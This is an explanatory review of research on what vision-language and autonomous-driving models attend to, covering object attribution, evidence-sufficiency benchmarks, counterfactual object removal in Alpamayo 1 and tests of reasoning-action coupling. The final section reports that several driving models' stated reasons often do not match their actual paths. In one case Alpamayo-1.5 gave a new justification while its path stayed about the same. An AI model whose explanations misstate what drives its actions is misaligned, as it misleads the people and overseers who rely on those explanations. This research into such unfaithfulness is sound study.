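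For a test on general photographs, GPT-4o wrote a question about each image and named the object needed to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 50% of cases for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 53% for Llama 3.2 Vision, 61% for GPT-4o and 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Always picking the most central object would have been right in 37% of cases. Goldshmidt concludes that the commercial models focus better on relevant objects. But the score depends on the quality of both the model and the explanation method. If LLaVA's answer doesn't depend on the right object, a faithful explanation should rank something else first, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

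*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (Goldshmidt, 2025) adapts PixelSHAP to driving. Three annotators chose objects at random in street images and wrote questions that required looking at those objects, such as "Which vehicle poses the greatest safety concern?" The dataset has 250 images, all from scenes on which the annotators largely agreed. Analyzing a scene with 10 to 15 objects typically takes 100 to 300 runs and 30 to 60 seconds.

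For the crosswalk question, text similarity is a poor measure of change in the answer. "It is safe to cross" and "It is not safe to cross" share most of their words and may get similar embeddings (the vectors that represent their meaning), although acting on the wrong one could be fatal. The probability of "Yes" would be a better measure where available.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, instead withhold evidence needed for an answer and check whether the model correctly abstains from answering. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, pairs each question with two selections of unedited nuScenes images. One contains everything needed for the answer, while the other lacks a necessary camera view or moment in time.

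The best model without extra training answered 67.31% of questions correctly when it had enough evidence. Only 21.55% of the question pairs met the full standard, which also required abstaining when evidence was missing and locating all the relevant regions. A version of this test for crossings could leave out the view showing the pedestrian signal. A model that still confidently answers "No" may be relying on general caution or on other parts of the scene.

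### Removing objects from the view of Alpamayo 1

Covering part of an image makes it look unnatural, and a model may react to the cover itself. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) instead used an image generator to replace objects with plausible background. They applied this method, which they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, to Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. Alpamayo 1 outputs a path for the car rather than an answer to a question, so the results show which objects affect that path but not how a question directs attention.

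The researchers selected 210 nuScenes scenes with 6 to 32 detected objects each and removed one object at a time, which gave 3,062 pairs of images. The model received a single image from the front camera, with the inputs from all other cameras set to zero. It generates several possible paths for each image, and the researchers averaged them. Their main measure is the average distance between the mean paths before and after the edit, taken over all T points in time:

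AD = (1/T) Σ ‖path after the edit at time t − original path at time t‖

| Removed object | Number | Mean shift (AD) | Cases with the largest shift in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 5.0% |

Traffic lights had a larger average effect than people or cars, although they take up few pixels. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. This would fit a model that stops for red, since the car might drive off without the red light but would keep moving as before without a green one. However, the researchers could determine the color of only 119 of the 531 lights, and the red ones may have been closer or larger. Changing the same light from red to green would be a better test.

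The importance of individual objects was much less consistent. Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which change the paths that the model samples. Only 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three, and 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. An object's highest and lowest ranks differed by 4.7 places on average. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would give an average gap of at least 7, so the rankings contain some information but a lot of noise.

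The researchers conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. A person on the crosswalk and two red lights all indicate that the car should stop, so removing one of them may change little. Hiding combinations of objects would test for this redundancy, which also appears in the example with the signal and the car. But unstable rankings could also come from random variation in the sampled paths. To estimate this variation, the researchers would need to measure how far the average path moves when they run the same unedited image with different seeds, but they do not report this figure.

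Some of the top-ranked objects look irrelevant. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect, and in others a pedestrian who had already crossed outranked one stepping into the car's path. Removing an object moved the model's best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model takes in the scene as a whole. One would also expect about half if the shifts had nothing to do with accuracy.

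The objects that ranked first were also larger, covering 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those that ranked second. Large objects may matter more for driving, but replacing more of the picture could also cause a larger shift by itself. Editing an equally large area of empty road would show how much of the shift comes from the edit itself.

### Inside Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues then traced the effects of the edits through the model's vision encoder, its 36-layer language model and the "trajectory expert" that generates the path. At each layer, they calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the original and edited images, so 0 means the two states point in the same direction.

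The encoder results are doubtful. The reported differences are around −10⁻⁷, but 1 minus a cosine similarity can't be negative. Numbers this small are typical rounding errors, and they would mean that the encoder produced almost the same vectors with and without the object. A measurement error is a more likely explanation for the negative values than the researchers' interpretation that the edited area is more consistent than the original.

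In the language model, the differences at the removed object's tokens stayed flat through layer 15. By layer 35, they had grown to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, while those for cars and bicycles remained near zero. For buses, the average difference over all image tokens was even larger, so removing a bus also changed how the model represented its surroundings. At the last token before the trajectory expert, the difference peaked at layers 20 to 25 and then shrank.

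The researchers sorted the edits into four groups. They split them at the median difference at the last token and at the median change in the path's accuracy:

| Group | Difference at the last token | Change in the path's accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | large | large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | small | small | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | large | small | 16.9% |
| Silent | small | large | 16.9% |

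Splitting at the medians makes the coupled and transparent groups about equal in size, and the decoupled and silent groups as well. The four shares therefore give only one finding, that the two measures agree in 66% of cases. They would agree in 50% if they were unrelated.

Panda and colleagues infer from the silent cases that some influence bypasses the last token. That is possible if the trajectory expert also reads other tokens, but the silent cases could also mean that the expert is extremely sensitive to small differences. They report that the expert amplifies the differences it receives by an average factor of 115 to 180, depending on object type. Such factors are hard to interpret when the starting differences are close to zero.

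The researchers also extracted the attention weights from the last token to the removed objects but published no results for these weights, so it is unknown whether removing the objects that receive the most attention changes the path most. Copying hidden states between the original and edited runs would show which layers carry the effect of removing an object.

### Stated reasons and actual paths

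Some driving models write a reason before they produce a path, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on that text. They edited the text in four models, left the images unchanged and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase to exclude the effect of wording alone. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

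The table gives the average shift in meters. For the third column, another language model rewrote the stated decision to contradict the original, for example by replacing "right" with "left".

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision contradicted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
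| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text had a larger effect than contradicting it, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the content, but even its shift was only 19.46% of the shift from blanking the cameras.

Blanking the cameras is a very demanding comparison because it removes all visual input. The contradicted decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 m more than a paraphrase did, which is enough to matter next to a pedestrian. It would be fairer to compare the shift with what the new instruction requires, since a small shift may be exactly right when the instruction changes from moving slightly right to moving slightly left.

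Manalu and colleagues also removed from the image the object that a model had named as its reason, then let the model write a new one. The model never cited the missing object as present or relevant in the new text, but its driving path did not always match that text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right to avoid a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, yet the path stayed about the same.

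Even without edits, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side given in its text in 71 of 155 cases, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121, both about as often as by chance. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. But the endpoint is a crude test for small maneuvers. A car that moves right around an obstacle may return to its lane before the path ends, and on a curved road the endpoint may mostly reflect the curve. AutoVLA's text and path could also agree because both follow the driving instruction the model receives.
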